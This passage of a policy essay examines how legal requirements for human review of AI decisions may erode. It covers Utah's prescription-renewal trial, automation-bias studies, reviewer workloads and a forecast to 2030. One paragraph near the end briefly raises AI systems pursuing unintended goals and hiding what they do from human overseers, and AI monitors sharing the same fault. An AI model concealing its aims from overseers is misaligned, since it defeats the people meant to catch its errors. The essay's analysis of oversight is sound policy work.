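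Business groups asked for changes and more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost. He also objected to presuming that software influenced a decision because the reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. This objection has some merit, but careful and careless reviewers will both usually agree with an accurate system, so an inspector can tell them apart only by checking how they handle the system's mistakes. Consumer and privacy groups wanted stronger rules, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

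### Utah's prescription trial

Renewing a prescription normally requires a person's approval, but in January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes new prescriptions and drugs such as opioid painkillers. Utah waived the requirement rather than repealing it, using a programme that lets the state suspend particular rules for companies testing AI. A pharmacist still fills the prescription and may notice a problem.

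Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a harmful mistake would rule out only a rate above about 1.2%. A system that made one harmful mistake in every 200 renewals would have a 29% chance of making none in the first 250. At one in 1,000, the chance would be 78%. The review could therefore expose a bad system, but it wasn't large enough to show that a fairly good one was as safe as a doctor. To show that, Utah would need to keep auditing renewals after the system began working alone and compare them with renewals by doctors, who also make mistakes.

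The trial could still do some good. A patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine because no appointment is available may be worse off than one whose renewal nobody reviewed. Governors made much the same argument when they dropped physician supervision of nurse anesthetists.

### New demands for human control

Politicians have also asked for more human control. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Burnham wants them included in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

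This came less than ten months after Britain's looser rules on automated decisions took effect. The two policies don't contradict each other, because the data law deals with dangers such as software wrongly refusing somebody a loan, while Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. But his principle doesn't yet specify who must be in control, what they must be able to see or how many systems each person may oversee. The earlier cases suggest that these details determine whether a mandate protects anyone.

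Some states are adding requirements too. Since July 2026, for example, Arizona law has required a medical director to personally review each denial of care made on medical grounds. But in October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. He had also vetoed the bills requiring drivers in self-driving trucks.

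### How often reviewers catch mistakes

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its mistakes, a habit called automation bias. Article 14 names this bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Experiments suggest that awareness isn't enough to prevent it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

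*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, their accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower.

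Reviewers can also adopt a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on human reviewers to prevent discrimination.

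None of these experiments reproduces a real job. Participants didn't face a lawsuit or an injured patient if they were wrong, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. On the other hand, the researchers planted errors in a large share of cases, and a reviewer who sees one mistake in several hundred cases will probably be less alert. The Michigan fraud cases described at the start, in which human involvement was associated with far fewer false accusations, suggest that reviewers can still help when a system is very bad.

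The legal scholar Ben Green used earlier evidence of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight that most of them require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed software look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposed that before a government agency can use software with human oversight, it should have to show that the software is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

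Johann Laux replied in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that better institutions could make oversight work, for example by having someone check the overseers and by making decisions in groups. Crootof and colleagues similarly favour designing each role around a specific purpose. These answers are compatible with Green's evidence, but they cost more than adding one reviewer, and a company cutting costs is likely to drop the second layer of checking first. Green's proposal would at least reveal such a cut, because the agency would have to test the oversight it planned to use.

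### When output grows tenfold

AI can greatly increase how much work people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per programmer did double. If colleagues review each other's code, someone who had spent five hours a week reviewing would then need ten, or would have to review twice as fast. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a reversal requires somebody to notice the fault, and some security flaws stay hidden for years.

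Suppose an insurer has 20 people who each spend six hours a day reviewing AI recommendations. The system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer with enough time catches 70% of the mistakes, and a hurried one catches 20%. The table shows what happens if output grows tenfold. In the fifth row, software selects the riskiest tenth of the recommendations for review, and that tenth contains half the mistakes.

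| Arrangement | Outputs a day | Time per review | Mistakes made | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Ten times as many reviewers | 10,000 | 7.2 minutes | 200 | 140 | 6 |
| Same reviewers check everything | 10,000 | 43 seconds | 200 | 40 | 16 |
| Same reviewers check a random tenth | 10,000 | 7.2 minutes | 200 | 14 | 19 |
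| Same reviewers check the riskiest tenth | 10,000 | 7.2 minutes | 200 | 70 | 13 |
| Random tenth, with a system ten times as accurate | 10,000 | 7.2 minutes | 20 | 1.4 | 2 |

Keeping the original protection would take 180 more reviewers, who would cost $18 million a year at $100,000 each. The insurer could save that money by having its existing staff spend 43 seconds on each case, and on paper a person would still have reviewed every one. The same staff would leave fewer mistakes if they concentrated on the riskiest tenth of cases, but a law that requires a person to review every decision would forbid this.

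In the last row, the reviewers catch almost nothing, yet customers face a third as many mistakes per decision as they did at the start. This is awkward for defenders of human review. Once the system's error rate had fallen from 2% to 0.6%, the insurer in this example could dismiss all 20 reviewers without leaving customers worse off, on average, than at the start. Whether a particular system has improved that much has to be measured, and an insurer that wants to cut staff shouldn't be the only one measuring it.

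Review on request is much cheaper than reviewing every decision because the work grows with the number of complaints. It also directs attention to people who believe a decision was wrong, but few people complain. KFF, a health research group, found that customers appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023. The insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, but even a much lower reversal rate among the rest would mean that many wrong denials stood.

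### Why oversight may erode

Cost and volume will push companies to reduce human oversight, as they pushed pharmacies and railroads, but faster. A pharmacy chain had to persuade a state to raise its legal ratio before one pharmacist could supervise more technicians. Article 14 sets no ratio, so an employer can give an overseer ten times as many decisions without asking anybody. It does require oversight to be "effective" and in proportion to the risk, which a strict regulator could use against an employer whose reviewer is overloaded, but an inspector has no number to check. Guidance may help, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on human oversight.

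The people who review AI decisions are in a weak position to defend that role. Pilots and conductors had unions whose members stood to lose their careers, but AI reviewers are spread across banks, hospitals, personnel departments and government offices, and many also do other work. They may welcome a tool that reduces their backlog. Rules that name a licensed profession have stronger defenders, so the Illinois therapy law and California's rule on denials of care will probably last longer than general rights to human review.

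Colorado's new statute gives affected people limited help because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. A rejected applicant who receives a worthless review can complain but can't sue under the statute.

### What could protect it

Liability gives companies a reason to keep people involved in automated decisions. If software wrongly denies a patient's treatment and nobody reviewed the decision, the insurer has little defence. But a company can get much of the same legal protection from a "liability sponge", a reviewer who takes the blame for errors but is too busy to correct them. Liability is therefore more likely to keep a person in the process than to ensure they have time to catch mistakes, unless courts ask how long each review took.

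A legal right to human involvement is harder to remove quietly than a staffing rule because it belongs to the public rather than to the workers who provide that involvement. European courts have also interpreted it broadly. The apparent retreat from weakening Article 22 suggests that the right has organized defenders even without a union. A legislature can still replace such a right with a weaker one, as Britain's did.

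In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But public support did not reliably predict which older mandates survived, and people often accept automation once it saves them time or money.

A major accident could matter more. In the earlier cases, accidents strengthened a mandate mainly when the operator was absent. If an unsupervised AI system kills patients or shuts down a power network, governments will probably require human supervision. If a reviewer approved the decision that caused the accident, the public may instead blame the reviewer or demand better software. Most wrong decisions about loans or benefits harm one person at a time, like a rushed pharmacist's mistakes, and are unlikely to prompt either response.

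### How AI differs from the older cases

An autopilot flies aircraft, but a general-purpose AI system can both screen job applicants and draft medical letters. One law may therefore cover thousands of different jobs, and a single rule will be too strict for some and too weak for others. One update can also change a system's behaviour everywhere at once, so reviewers at many companies that use the same model may all encounter the same new kind of mistake in the same week.

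AI improves much faster than aircraft did. A careful trial of human review can take longer than the tested system stays in use, so either side can dismiss the results as out of date. But AI makes some evidence much easier to collect. Airlines need years of flights to measure rare accidents, while a large company can run an AI system on a million old cases in a few days and compare the results with what an expert panel would have decided.

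For some tasks, removing the person could improve the results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, companies will argue that requiring a human causes errors, an argument nobody could credibly make against requiring a second pilot.

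This argument works only for reviewers whose job is to correct ordinary mistakes. A person may also be there in case an AI system pursues something its operators didn't intend. That job matters more as systems become more capable, because they can do more damage and may be better at hiding what they are doing. But human overseers may not be able to do it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. Using another AI as a monitor could help an overseer keep up, but two similar systems could share the same fault.

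### A forecast

Repeal is the least likely result, because lawmakers seldom need to repeal a requirement that costs little to satisfy on paper. Still, the readiness of a replacement explained more of the earlier cases than any other factor, and AI is quickly becoming ready to make routine decisions. The closest precedents are the pharmacist and the collaborating doctor, whose roles stayed in law in many states while supervision became lighter or more remote. Most general oversight duties will probably weaken in the same way, through postponements, exemptions for low-risk uses and growing caseloads for reviewers.

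Article 14 has about a 90% chance of still being EU law at the end of 2030, and there is about an even chance that the EU will have postponed or narrowed it again by then. There is perhaps a 70% chance that most routine reviewers of high-risk systems would fail at least one of the earlier tests for nominal supervision. These are rough judgments and could be badly wrong, because they extrapolate from nine older mandates to a technology that is changing much faster.

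Requirements that a person make the decision should last longer where the decision is rare, serious and already belongs to a licensed profession. They should therefore last longer for denials of medical care than for prescription renewals. It is hardest to predict whether requirements for human control of the most powerful AI systems will last. The financial pressure to remove people is enormous, but governments have begun to treat losing control as a danger in itself, and one alarming incident could produce strict rules within weeks, as the Lac-Mégantic derailment did in Canada.

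Much of this loss would be harmless if companies had to show that their systems didn't make serious mistakes more often without reviewers than with them. The AI laws mostly lack such a test. Article 14 doesn't require a company to prove that its overseers catch errors, and it doesn't exempt a company that can prove its system is safer without them. Companies could therefore end up keeping reviewers who serve no purpose and overloading the ones who catch errors.

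### Signs to watch

| Date | Event | Sign of erosion | Sign of durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Colorado's law and California's privacy rules take effect | Colorado weakens its review standard, or a court blocks the law | Final rules keep a trained reviewer with time to examine the evidence |
| During 2027 | EU negotiations on data law | The final text loosens Article 22 | Article 22 keeps its restriction |
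| During 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency | The Manchester Compact contains only a general principle | It requires tests of whether people can stop a system |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for every EU country to have a "sandbox" for supervised AI tests | Companies use test results to seek exemptions without measuring review | Tests measure how many errors overseers catch |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 14 starts to apply to hiring, credit and similar systems | Another postponement | Regulators inspect reviewers' workloads |
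| August 2, 2028 | Article 14 starts to apply to AI in regulated products | Further exemptions for whole industries | The date holds |
| January 1, 2030 | Colorado companies lose their right to correct violations before enforcement | Legislators extend the right | Penalties for nominal reviews |

The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a privacy research group, reports the sandbox deadline. Utah's trial has no single date to watch. If the state makes the trial permanent without publishing how often the system and doctors each made harmful mistakes, other states will have very little evidence for judging whether to follow its precedent.

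The most useful sign of eroding oversight would be the share of errors planted to test them that human reviewers catch, which few companies now publish. A fall in that share would reveal erosion years before a change in the law, and a high share would be the best argument for keeping the reviewers.
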